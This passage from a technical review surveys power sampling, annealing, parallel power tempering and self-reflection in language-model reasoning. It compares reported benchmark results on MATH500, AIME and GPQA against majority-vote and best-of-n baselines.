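| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 31.9% |

On MATH500, selection with copying also matched Power-SMC on the instruction-tuned version of the model and came within a point of it on Phi-3.5-mini. On GPQA, selection with copying did worse than low-temperature sampling with all three models, while best-of-n did slightly better than Power-SMC. So a simple method did about as well as Power-SMC on each benchmark, but the method differed between the two. The GPQA results are weak evidence, because the test has only 198 four-option questions and models this small score not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

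The best evidence on the other side comes from Zhou and colleagues, who compared their sampler with best-of-n. They gave best-of-n at least as many tokens as the sampler generated, including those in rejected versions. They then chose the text with the highest average log-probability. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, the sampler scored 78.8%, compared with 75.7% for best-of-n with ordinary samples and 74.4% with low-temperature ones. The sampler beat both versions of best-of-n in five of six combinations of model and benchmark, although its lead over ordinary best-of-n on the AIME problems could be due to chance.

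Revising a text therefore seems to achieve more than choosing among finished texts with the same amount of compute. But Zhou and colleagues did not include majority voting in this comparison, or selection with periodic copying, which also intervenes before the texts are finished.

### Training a model to match the power distribution

Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the power distribution directly, so that they could assess its value as a target separately from the faults of the samplers. They rewarded each text by its log-probability under the original model and penalised departures from that model. With the right balance between reward and penalty, the optimum is exactly the power distribution.

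The results varied by model. At power 4, the trained version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, compared with 76.9% and 35.8% for Power-SMC on the original model. Phi-3.5-mini scored 43.6% on MATH500, better than low-temperature sampling but worse than the 46.6% of Power-SMC. Qwen2.5-7B-Base collapsed into very short answers and had no usable score.

This collapse follows from the definition of the power distribution, because longer texts tend to have lower total probabilities. A ten-token guess with a probability of 0.5 per token has a total probability of about 1 in 1,000, while a careful 700-token solution with a probability of 0.98 per token has one of about 1 in 1.4 million. The guess is therefore about 1,400 times as likely as the solution, and raising both probabilities to the power 4 makes it more than a trillion times as likely.

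Talwar and colleagues conclude that the samplers avoid this problem because they do not reach their target. On MATH500, Karan and Du's sampler wrote slightly longer answers than the ordinary model, 679 tokens compared with 600.

A lower power may be a better target. In Talwar and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training towards power 1.5 raised pass@k for large k, while higher powers reduced it. *PowerFlow* (2026), which describes another training method, recommends power 4 for base models but only 2 for instruction-tuned ones, because earlier training has already sharpened their distributions.

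*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports gains of up to 23.0 points on MATH500 across several model families, compared with the untrained model at the same temperature. It uses sequential Monte Carlo to generate and weight the training examples. The models learned sharpening that corresponded to powers of only 1.19 to 2.02, so these gains do not contradict the collapse that Talwar and colleagues observed at power 4.

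### When is a more probable text a better one?

Even a perfect sampler helps only if the correct texts tend to be the more probable ones. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies this condition separately for each question. Let P be the chance of a correct answer under the power distribution, and let δ be the average log-probability of correct texts minus that of incorrect ones, with both averages taken under the same distribution. Differentiating P with respect to α gives

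dP/dα = P × (1 − P) × δ.

A small increase in the power therefore helps when δ is positive and hurts when it is negative. In Zenn and Geiping's measurements, δ appears to have no consistent sign on most benchmarks other than MATH500, which is also a standard test for power sampling. The method also improves results on HumanEval, so its benefit extends beyond mathematics, but the MATH500 results may still make it look more general than it is.

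Raising probabilities to a power can also make a correct answer less likely when its probability is divided among several wordings. In the apple version of the two-step example, the correct answer, 9, has a total probability of 60%, divided among four wordings. At power 4, this total falls to 11%, because the distribution treats each wording as a separate, less probable text. A majority vote over many samples then gives 27.

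Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found losses of this kind with real models. They drew eight texts per problem and compared an ordinary vote, or a similar consensus rule for code, with a version that weighted each text as power 4 requires. The weighted version did worse in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The worst case was a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on olympiad-level mathematics, where accuracy fell from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% accuracy of a single unselected text.

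Because there are so few texts and their probabilities differ so much, the weighting probably often amounts to picking the most probable text, which may favour short ones. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against selecting by total probability than against revising a text.

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) proposes applying the power to the total probability of each final answer instead of the probability of each text. In the apple example, if both endings after B give 27, a power of 4 raises the probability of 9 from 60% to 84%. With an infinite power, this method always returns the answer with the largest total probability, which a majority vote over many samples also converges on.

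### Higher scores are not evidence of escape

Scores are hard to compare across these papers. Ordinary samples from Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.8% on MATH500 in Karan and Du's experiments, 39.0% in Talwar and colleagues', and 35.9% in Zhou and colleagues'. These differences are larger than most of the gains at issue. The low-temperature scores agree much better, at 62.8%, 63.1% and 62.3% respectively, and the samplers consistently beat them by several points. So on problems like these, searching for more probable text tends to find better answers.

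But researchers can't tell from a higher score how the program reached the answer. It may start with a wrong approach and revise it into a right one, or it may generate several texts and keep a probable one that was right from the beginning. To distinguish these, researchers would have to follow individual runs and count how often an accepted revision replaced a wrong early step with a correct one. Zhou and colleagues' labels record where the cuts fell, but not what the accepted revisions changed.

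In the runs that Talwar and colleagues traced at high powers, the sampler settled on a probable text and then rarely left it, which looks more like hill climbing than escaping a local optimum. A better sampler would not help when the wrong approach is more probable than the right one, because the right approach is even rarer under the power distribution than under ordinary sampling.

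## Do annealing and parallel tempering help a sampler escape wrong reasoning?

A program that samples from the power distribution tends to settle on a probable text and stay there. Simulated annealing and parallel tempering are long-established remedies for this problem in physics and statistics. Both use a high temperature to explore and a low one to concentrate on the best candidates. For whole texts, a temperature of T is equivalent to a power of 1/T, so a high temperature is a low power. In 2026 researchers tried both methods on language models and reported gains. The gains from tempering are small, though, and a plain majority vote that uses as many tokens does about as well.

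### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing looks for the candidate with the lowest value of some score h, such as the length of a delivery route. At each step, the program proposes a random change. It always accepts a change that does not raise h, and it accepts one that raises h by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T). The temperature T starts high and falls during the run. If Δ is 2, that probability is 37% at T = 2, 14% at T = 1 and 0.03% at T = 0.25. The program therefore explores widely at first and ends up as little more than a hill climber. If it started at a low temperature, it would get stuck at the nearest local optimum, according to the textbook section *Simulated Annealing*.

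There is a guarantee that the search ends at the best candidate, but only if the temperature falls very slowly, roughly as

Tₙ = a / log(n + b),

where n is the step number and a and b are positive constants. Under this schedule, halving the temperature takes about the square of the number of steps. If b is negligible and the temperature reaches 0.9 at step 100, it reaches 0.25 at about step 16 million. The textbook calls this schedule "excruciatingly slow". Practical programs cool much faster and give up the guarantee.

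### Annealing whole texts

*Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models* (Hu and Zhu, 2026) adds a cooling schedule to Karan and Du's sampler, which repeatedly cuts and rewrites a text. The temperature falls from 0.90 to 0.25 by the same factor at every step, so the power, which is the inverse of the temperature, rises from about 1.1 to 4. Texts could have up to 512 tokens.

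The test used theory-of-mind questions, which ask what a character in a story believes. In one story, rain makes a river overflow, which opens a valve. Carlos has not seen this and asks a neighbour to open the valve, and the model has to infer from the request that Carlos thinks it is closed. The 200 stories came from the BigToM benchmark, and each had a version where the character sees the change (true belief) and one where the character does not (false belief). Every question has two possible answers, so random guessing is right half the time.

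The models were Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, all with fewer than 4 billion parameters. When they answered directly, they got 57.5% to 86% of the true-belief questions right but only 40% to 46.5% of the false-belief ones, which is worse than guessing. For Phi and LLaMA, chain-of-thought prompting and sampling at a fixed temperature tended to help with true beliefs and hurt with false ones. Qwen3 often improved on false beliefs, reaching 64.5% at a fixed temperature of 0.90. Annealing gave the best combined results on the two kinds of question, with its largest gains on false beliefs. Hu and Zhu present the annealing accuracies only in a chart, so the exact size of the gain is hard to state.

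The fixed-temperature runs are a reasonable baseline because they made the same number of revisions as the annealed runs. But Hu and Zhu tested fixed temperatures only at the two ends of the schedule, 0.90 and 0.25. A fixed temperature of about 0.5 might have done as well as annealing. They also did not compare annealing with best-of-n or a majority vote at equal compute. With 200 questions of each kind, chance alone can shift accuracy by three or four points.

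Hu and Zhu point out that a correct choice between two answers is also weak evidence of correct reasoning. At a fixed low temperature, LLaMA generated one answer in which the rain had opened the valve, followed by the conclusion that the valve must have been open before the rain. Hu and Zhu found the annealed answers more coherent, with more attention to what the character could have seen, but they based this on reading examples, not on a systematic count.

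### Swapping texts between chains

Annealing cools only once, so a chain that is in the wrong region when the temperature gets low will probably stay there. Parallel tempering runs several chains at different fixed temperatures and lets neighbouring chains exchange their candidates throughout the run. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied this to language models under the name Parallel Power Tempering. Each chain samples from the model's power distribution at its own power, and the lower the power, the flatter the distribution and the more freely the chain moves.

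Suppose a chain with power α holds text x, and a sharper chain with power β holds text y. The probability of this arrangement is proportional to p(x)^α × p(y)^β. After a swap, it would be proportional to p(y)^α × p(x)^β. The Metropolis-Hastings rule needs only the ratio of these two quantities, so the program accepts the swap with probability

min{1, exp[(β − α) × (log p(x) − log p(y))]}.

Suppose the chains use powers of 2 and 4. If the flatter chain holds a text with log-probability −100 and the sharper one holds a text with −103, the exponent is (4 − 2) × 3 = 6, and the program always accepts the swap. If the texts are reversed, the exponent is −6, and the program accepts the swap 0.25% of the time. More probable texts therefore tend to move to the sharper chain, and less probable ones to the flatter chain, which can change them more easily. The program has already stored both log-probabilities,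 so a swap doesn't require running the model again.

Suppose the only way to get from the text at −103 to the one at −100 is through a text at −106. A chain that rewrites text at a temperature of 1 accepts the step down to −106 about one time in 20 at power 2, but only one time in 8,100 at power 4. The power-2 chain can cross and then pass the result to the stuck power-4 chain.

Chains with powers as far apart as 2 and 4 rarely swap texts, because real texts differ too much in probability. The flatter chain usually holds the less probable text, so most proposed swaps are unfavourable. If the log-probabilities differ by 10, the program accepts an unfavourable swap between powers 2 and 4 about once in 500 million attempts, but it accepts 22% of them if the powers differ by only 0.15. Theodoropoulos and colleagues therefore used closely spaced powers: 2.35, 2.5, 2.7 and 2.9 for MATH500, and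 1.8 to 2.4 for the AIME problems. With Qwen3-8B, the program accepted about one swap in five on both benchmarks. However, even the flattest chain for MATH500 is much sharper than the model's own distribution, which limits how widely it can explore.

On MATH500, the program extends all four chains together, by up to 4,096 tokens each, and then runs ten rounds of revision. In each round, it cuts and rewrites the text in every chain, then proposes swaps between neighbouring chains, starting with the flattest pair, so a text can move up several levels in a single pass. The program repeats this for a second block of tokens and returns the text in the sharpest chain. In one run that Theodoropoulos and colleagues traced, the returned text had started in the flattest chain and passed through every level.

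### An error that only shortens texts

Theodoropoulos and colleagues also found an error in the program that Karan and Du released. When it rewrites the end of a text, it can shorten the text but never lengthen it, because it limits the new version to the current number of tokens. The Metropolis-Hastings rule forbids moves that cannot be reversed, but the program accepts some of them because it compares the two versions only up to the end of the shorter one. Swaps cannot correct this, since they only move existing texts.

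In a small example, a model writes at most two tokens, each equally likely to be "a" or an end marker. It can produce the end marker alone (probability 1/2), "a" and then the end marker (1/4), or "aa" (1/4). Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so a correct sampler produces a two-token text a third of the time. The faulty sampler eventually reaches a one-token text and can never write two tokens again. In the long run, half of its outputs are a single unfinished "a", which a correct sampler never produces.

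The correction lets every rewrite run up to the same maximum length, however short the current text is. It accounts for about half of the method's advantage over Karan and Du's sampler on MATH500. With Qwen3-8B, their original program scored 82.2%, below ordinary sampling at 83.9%. A single corrected chain scored 85.3%, and the full method with four chains and swaps scored 88.0%. The correction also reduced the share of answers cut off by the token limit from 12.2% to 9.5%.

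*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) followed Karan and Du's method with a different model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and reports a similar problem with unfinished answers. On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, the sampler scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, although it did better on the 30 problems from 2025 (13.8% against 9.6%). The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The shortening error might explain some of this, but the paper does not test for it.

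### Do the swaps earn their cost?

Running four chains takes more compute than running one, so a higher score alone does not show that the swaps help. The same question arises with Ising machines, which are specialised hardware for optimisation problems. In *Probabilistic Algorithms for Ising Machines from Optimization to Generative AI*, Delacour, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that anyone who builds in parallel tempering should first compare it with the simpler method of running annealing several times independently and keeping the best result. On spin glasses, a standard family of hard test problems from physics, tempering with adaptive temperatures has beaten independent annealing, but the margin can be modest.

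Theodoropoulos and colleagues did not test annealing, but they ran several other controls, including a single corrected chain with extra rounds of revision, the full method's chains without swaps, and best-of-n, which drew independent samples from the model. They matched compute by decoded tokens, including those in rejected rewrites. On MATH500, the full method used 89,000 tokens per problem, enough for at least ten ordinary answers of the maximum length, and the single chain used 131,000.

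The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Qwen3-8B. "One text" is the accuracy of a single returned answer, which for best-of-n and the chains without swaps comes from the text with the highest probability. "Vote" is the accuracy of a majority vote over all the texts a method produced.

| Method | MATH500, one text | MATH500, vote | AIME, one text | AIME, vote | GPQA, one text | GPQA, vote |
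|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain, more revision | 85.6 | – | 75.3 | – | 59.1 | – |
| Several chains, no swaps | 86.0 | 87.4 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 57.6 | 58.9 |
| Independent samples | 84.6 | 90.3 | 72.8 | 78.6 | 56.5 | 60.1 |
| Parallel Power Tempering | 88.0 | 90.0 | 78.3 | 81.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 |

When each method returns one text, tempering scores highest on all three benchmarks. On MATH500, it leads the chains without swaps by 2.0 points, or ten problems out of 500. If those chains also return the text from the sharpest chain, as tempering does, they score 84.9% and the lead grows to 3.1 points. In the main experiments, the method's MATH500 score had a standard deviation of 0.6 points across five runs, so the lead is probably not just sampling noise.

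The AIME results are much less certain. The set has only 60 questions, so the leads of 3.0 and 1.6 points amount to about two questions and one question, and the standard deviation across runs was 2.6 points. The best reason to take these leads seriously is that tempering also beat both controls on every benchmark in the comparison when used with the smaller Qwen3-4B.

A majority vote over independent samples scored 90.3% on MATH500, compared with 88.0% for the single text from tempering, and matched tempering on AIME and GPQA. So a user who wants the most accurate answer to this kind of question can do as well by voting over plain samples with the same number of tokens. Voting also doesn't require choosing powers or passing information between chains. A vote over the tempered chains does no better than a vote over independent samples on MATH500, but it scores 3.1 points higher on AIME and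 1.5 points higher on GPQA, a difference of two or three questions on each.

Tempering may be more useful when answers are hard to choose between by majority vote, as with computer programs. Tempering solved 58.4% of the programming-contest problems in LiveCodeBench, compared with 54.9% for the single chain with more revision. But the comparison with independent samples did not include programming, where running a few tests could identify a good sample.

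The gain from swaps also does not show that the sampler escaped from wrong reasoning. Swaps favour probable texts, so they partly select among the chains while they are still growing, whereas without swaps selection happens only at the end. Theodoropoulos and colleagues do not report how often a swap replaced a wrong approach in the sharpest chain with a right one.

### Swapping between texts of different lengths

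*Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces another way to exchange texts between chains. The chains hold texts of different lengths. In a swap, the program removes the last block of tokens from the longer text and adds a newly written block to the shorter one. All the chains have the same power, so this does not test whether exploring at a lower power helps.

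On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this method scored 74.6% at power 4, compared with 68.5% for low-temperature sampling. It also used its budget more efficiently than Karan and Du's sampler. According to the paper's abstract, its methods scale better than best-of-n, but in its own results, choosing the most probable of several independent samples did better than the swapping method.

The swapping method kept a more varied set of candidates than the paper's other method, a form of sequential Monte Carlo. Sequential Monte Carlo gave better single answers, but its pass@k rose only slightly with k, and the swapping method's pass@k eventually overtook that of sequential Monte Carlo. The added variety would help a user who has a reliable verifier.

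### When the right text is not the probable one

All these methods search for text to which the model assigns high probability. In the example with powers 2 and 4, suppose the text with log-probability −103 is correct and the text with log-probability −100 is wrong. If the flatter chain finds the correct text while the sharper chain holds the wrong one, the program rejects the swap 99.75% of the time. Theodoropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the model's confidence in the returned texts does not show that they are correct.

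A vote does not always solve this problem either. Yang and colleagues found that raising probabilities to a power can increase the total probability of correct texts while increasing that of the most popular wrong answer even more. They also note that the same power changes the distribution much more on some problems than on others, because the spread of log-probabilities differs. Swap rates depend on this spread too, so powers that work well on average for a benchmark may be too far apart for some of its problems.

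Tempering can also fail to find the most probable text. Suppose a model gives one text a probability of 0.001 and divides the rest equally among a million others. At power 4, that one text has almost all the probability. But the flattest chain, at power 1, would hold it only 0.1% of the time, so it has little chance of finding the text and passing it on. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with Diffusion Paths* (2026) describes a general form of this weakness. When a distribution's peaks differ in width, changing the temperature also changes their relative weights. For some such distributions, the time tempering needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, whatever temperatures the program uses.

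No one seems to have independently replicated Hu and Zhu's annealing results or Parallel Power Tempering yet. Talwar and colleagues tested only earlier power samplers, not tempering.

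## Do reasoning models explore alternatives when they think longer?

Tree searches and samplers use a program outside the model to store candidates, return to earlier steps and compare results. A reasoning model might do all of this within one long chain of thought. Its chains contain phrases such as "wait" and "let me try another approach", and they often reach several answers before the final one. These phrases do not prove that the model is exploring, because it may be repeating an approach it has already tried or checking an answer that it will keep regardless of the result.

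### What a systematic search would look like

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, treat reasoning as a search problem with states, allowed moves and goals. They call an exploration systematic if it makes only allowed moves, reaches at least one goal and contains no superfluous states. A state is superfluous if removing it, alone or with others, would leave a valid exploration with the same number of goals and dead ends. A systematic search may therefore follow wrong branches, because each dead end rules something out, but it must not follow the same one twice.

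Lu and colleagues tested six reasoning models from 2025 or slightly earlier on tasks with a known procedure, such as factorising a number or playing the Game of 24. The models had to write their reasoning in a fixed notation so a program could check every step. Some chains skipped whole regions of the search space, while others repeated states or restored the wrong partial solution when trying to backtrack. Given the numbers 2, 8, 12 and 13, one model tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 at least three times before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2) = 24. Another repeated the same loop 90 times and ran out of tokens.

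Lu and colleagues suggest that the models repeat themselves because they keep no list of visited states and tend to detect only recent repetitions. All the earlier attempts remain in the text, but the models have to find them.

### How skipped branches add up

Even a small tendency to skip branches can ruin a deep search, just as a small chance of a bad cut at each step can ruin a beam search. Suppose each step of a problem offers two branches, the tree has depth d, and m of its endings are solutions. A searcher keeps the branch that leads to a given solution with probability q at each of d − 1 decisions, so it reaches that solution with probability q^(d−1). Its chance of finding at least one of the m solutions is

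1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

The table shows the result for q = 0.9, which means that the searcher overlooks the right branch one time in ten.

| Depth | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 14% | 77% |
| 40 | 2% | 15% |

When a problem has ten solutions, the searcher almost always succeeds at depth 5 and usually fails at depth 40, although it searches the same way at both depths. A benchmark of short problems with many solutions would not reveal this fault.

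The formula treats the solutions as independent, although similar ones tend to be lost together, as in beam search. It also assumes enough tokens to search the whole tree, but the tree has about a trillion endings at depth 40, so a real chain of thought would run out first. If the omissions are random, starting again helps, and by the same formula ten independent runs at depth 40 would find a solution 81% of the time.

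Lu and colleagues measured coverage by asking six models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to list every distinct ordering of a set of items. As the number of orderings grew, the share that each model found fell, and it fell sooner for the smaller models. Listing every ordering is a stricter test than most reasoning problems, which need only one solution.

### Losing track of the search

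Later experiments suggest that models often fail at search because they lose track of which states they have already visited, even when they choose the next state sensibly. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) examined 24,000 responses from small models trained to write out searches. The models picked the wrong state to extend only about once in 10,000 chances, but 92% of first errors came at steps where the model had to recognise whether a state was new or already seen. In models trained on a mixture of two search strategies, errors of this kind fell from 184.5 to 0.66 per 10,000 steps as model size grew from 100 million to 600 million parameters, so the weakness may disappear in better models.

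*SokoBench* (2026) found the same kinds of failure in larger reasoning models playing Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The levels were corridors with almost no choices, yet the models revisited positions and wrote down impossible ones. Most of the errors came from miscounting.

Backtracking also depends on how a model was trained. *BODHI* (2026) placed models at about 2,500 dead ends in mazes, where the only way to continue was to reverse the last move. Models trained with reinforcement learning were more likely to reverse than distilled models, which learn by imitating another model's outputs.

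### What happens after the first answer

Mathematics problems have no agreed list of states, so researchers look at the answers in a chain instead. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 chains from each of eight open reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks. Another language model marked every line that gave a possible answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of the marks in a sample. Kang and colleagues use "reflection" to mean the text between one possible answer and the next.

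Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 90% figure makes reflection look worse than it is, because a model that has the right answer should keep it. The rate at which wrong answers are followed by right ones is more informative. In the smaller models that Kang and colleagues trained themselves, that rate was only about 4 to 6%.

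Even so, a few corrections can be worth having. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer saved 29.9% of its tokens but lowered its average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. On the 2025 AIME problems, which are among the hardest in the set, accuracy fell by 5.8 points.

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which 85 to 95% of Qwen3-8B's rechecks only confirmed earlier work. This supports the finding but does not extend it to newer models, since Qwen3-8B was one of the original eight models. Models have a related weakness when they revise finished work. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) found that they mostly repeated the same kind of mistake.

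### Exploration before the first answer

Counting from the first answer leaves out the earlier reasoning, in which the model may have tried and rejected several approaches. This is more likely on hard problems, where the first answer comes later in the chain.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for changes of answer during reasoning in three open models. They cut each chain after every sentence and made the model answer immediately. Many chains included one or more confident guesses that the model later dropped. A single sentence then typically raised confidence in the final answer sharply, and the rest of the chain barely changed it. This rise came after 13 to 23% of the tokens for a Gemma 4 model and after 43 to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. On MATH500, gpt-oss-20b's chains with a dropped guess were more than twice as long as those that went straight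 to the final answer.

The text before the jump influenced the answer much more than the text after it. When Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers before the jump, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of cases, compared with 95% when they altered a fifth of the numbers after it. Part of that gap is expected, because the model could still read the original derivation in the second case.

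These models do revise their answers, mostly before they commit to one, but the range of guesses seems narrow. When gpt-oss-20b solved the same MATH500 problem twice, the guesses it dropped both times typically made up 71% of all the guesses made in either chain. The model appears to try the same few wrong answers each time. The study kept only chains in which reasoning had greatly increased the model's confidence, so it provides little evidence about chains that achieved nothing.

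Other evidence points to useful corrections early in a chain. According to *FoE* (2026), 67.1% of the responses to errors within a model's first solution were true corrections, while in later solutions most corrections were fake or missing. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which steps of a chain the final answer depended on. In DeepSeek-R1's solutions to AIME problems, the answer did not depend on most of the wrong steps, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning.

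*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, all with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Among MATH500 chains with at least one detected failure, the reasoning models still reached the right answer 40.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the ordinary models. Among such chains on LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, the ordinary models did better, with 24.5% correct compared with 11.1% for the reasoning models.

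They also sampled eight chains for each of 250 MATH500 problems from a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model. On the same problem, chains with self-correction were 27 points more accurate than chains without it, while chains that considered alternative hypotheses were only 5 points more accurate than those that did not. This suggests that fixing a particular mistake matters more than listing other possibilities. However, the model that labelled the chains had access to the correct answers, so it may have been more likely to label a step a correction when the chain reached the right answer.

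### Why reflection in training data helps

Training on chains full of reflection makes models more accurate, which is odd if reflection rarely changes an answer. Kang and colleagues built six training sets from correct chains, cutting the chains at the first answer in one set, at the second in the next, and so on. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the sets with longer chains covered fewer problems.

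Two small models trained on chains with six answers were on average 4.05 points more accurate than the same models trained on chains with one answer. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later reflection for 0.3. Adding more examples of successful corrections made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that a chain with many reflections exposes a model to several ways of solving the same problem, which makes it more likely to start with a good one.

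Reinforcement learning also mainly improved the first answers of two models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, first answers improved by 7.7 points, while the contribution of later reflection grew by 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. A model can therefore benefit from exploration in its training data without exploring much more when it answers a question.

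### Early guesses

Models sometimes seem to start reflecting because their reasoned answer conflicts with a guess. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) made reasoning models answer each question 64 times without reasoning. On the 2024 AIME problems, the most common guess was right for at most one problem in 30. Yet the models wrote 24 to 43% more on the half of the problems where their guesses were farthest from their reasoned answers. On one problem, DeepSeek-R1 guessed about 20 without reasoning. When it reasoned, it worked out the correct answer, 211, and then kept checking it.

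To test whether the guess caused the extra checking, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the prompt as soon as a 14-billion-parameter model reached its first answer. The model then wrote 31 to 53% less after that answer, with little change in accuracy. The deletion also prevented the model from checking its work against the question, which may explain some of the reduction. In a second experiment, they trained guesses into the model. Wrong guesses increased the extra checking, and accurate ones reduced it.

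A model may also settle on an answer early and use the rest of the chain to justify it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut chains at regular intervals and recorded how often the model already gave its eventual answer. On commonsense questions, chains with this early confidence contained 0.47 logical flaws on average, compared with 0.17 in chains where confidence grew gradually. On graduate-level science questions, the difference was small, at 2.78 and 2.50.

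Larger pretrained models were more prone to becoming confident early. When the researchers added a reward for gaining confidence gradually to reinforcement learning, accuracy on hard Countdown arithmetic puzzles rose by 42 points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, and pass@64 on AIME rose by 6.6 points.

The first steps of reasoning can lead a model to commit early to a wrong answer, even when it initially favored the correct one. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. In 33.8% of its wrong chains, the model had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint. In these chains, the correct option scored slightly higher than the wrong one before any reasoning (0.285 against 0.268). After a quarter of the chain, the wrong option led, and it stayed ahead to the end.

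### Continuing from a wrong beginning

Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, tested how well DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B recovers from a bad start on the 2024 AIME problems. They took reasoning chains that had ended in a wrong answer and kept only the first 0, 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 tokens. The model continued from each beginning 16 times. The longer the beginning, the less often the model reached the right answer. Wen and colleagues call this "Tunnel Vision", meaning that the first steps lock the model into a poor line of reasoning.

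Accuracy has to fall as the beginnings get longer, because a model given the whole of a wrong chain would nearly always give the wrong answer. The drop within the first 1,600 tokens is more informative because the model still had plenty of room to change course. The researchers chose the beginnings by the final answer rather than by where the mistake was, so some may contain no mistake.

*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) trains a model to continue from failed attempts and evaluates the method with a similar test, in which the model is given 10 to 90% of a wrong chain. Another possible remedy is to make models better at finding the mistake. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) argues that search within one chain depends on the model's ability to locate early errors. A 4-billion-parameter model could often identify the exact step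 where the researchers had inserted an error, but the chains involved simple arithmetic and equation solving, where each step is easy to check.

To avoid the problem, Wen and colleagues trained a model to write several lines of reasoning in parallel. Each line opens with its own special token and cannot draw on the others. When one line finishes, they all stop, and the model reads them together and writes a final answer. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks for two model sizes.

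| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One chain, up to 16K tokens | 49.2% | 67.4% |
| One chain, up to 128K tokens | 49.8% | 68.9% |
| Majority vote over 8 chains, up to 16K each | 60.4% | 76.4% |
| ParaThinker, 8 lines, up to 16K each | 63.2% | 77.0% |

A plain majority vote accounts for most of the gain over a single chain with the smaller model and nearly all of it with the larger one. The trained summary adds another 2.8 points with the smaller model and 0.6 with the larger. It may be more useful for tasks such as programming, where answers are hard to count as votes, but the experiments covered only mathematics.

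The single chain gained almost nothing from a budget eight times as large. But the budget was only an upper limit, and a model that stops early doesn't use all of it. To find out what happens when a model writes more, researchers have to make it continue.

### Making a model think longer

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, made models reason for longer by inserting "Wait" whenever they were about to stop. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average chain grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% by 15,980 tokens. The same rise and fall appeared in three small distilled models on three mathematics benchmarks.

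They explain this by comparing a model's answers to a bell curve. Suppose the reward follows another bell curve, whose centre is a distance D away. If s is the sum of the two variances, the average reward is proportional to

(1/√s) × exp(−D²/(2s)),

which is highest when s = D². If the answers are concentrated in the wrong place, spreading them out at first brings more of them near the reward. Spreading them further wastes more of them. On this account, "Wait" works like a higher temperature and makes the answers more varied without improving the reasoning. In one of the models, Ghosal and colleagues did find that the answers became more varied as they added thinking.

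The analogy is loose because a mathematics problem usually gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. The early rise in accuracy could also come from the model correcting its mistakes. The later fall is easier to interpret, because a model that continues long after it would have stopped can replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that longer reasoning can hurt larger models too. One of their questions describes an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90% as it reasoned for longer. Sometimes it considered the simple answer and then went back to the distracting numbers, so it did explore an alternative but chose the wrong one.

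The effect of longer reasoning on accuracy can depend on why the chains are long. Gema and colleagues tested two setups. In one, the prompt asked for more reasoning. In the other, the model chose how much to reason, and the researchers sampled five chains per question and ranked them by length. On logic puzzles, at least three models improved when the prompt asked for more reasoning, but longer chains were generally less accurate when the models chose the length. A model may write more when it is having trouble with a puzzle, so the second result does not show that length caused the errors. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high as reasoning got longer.

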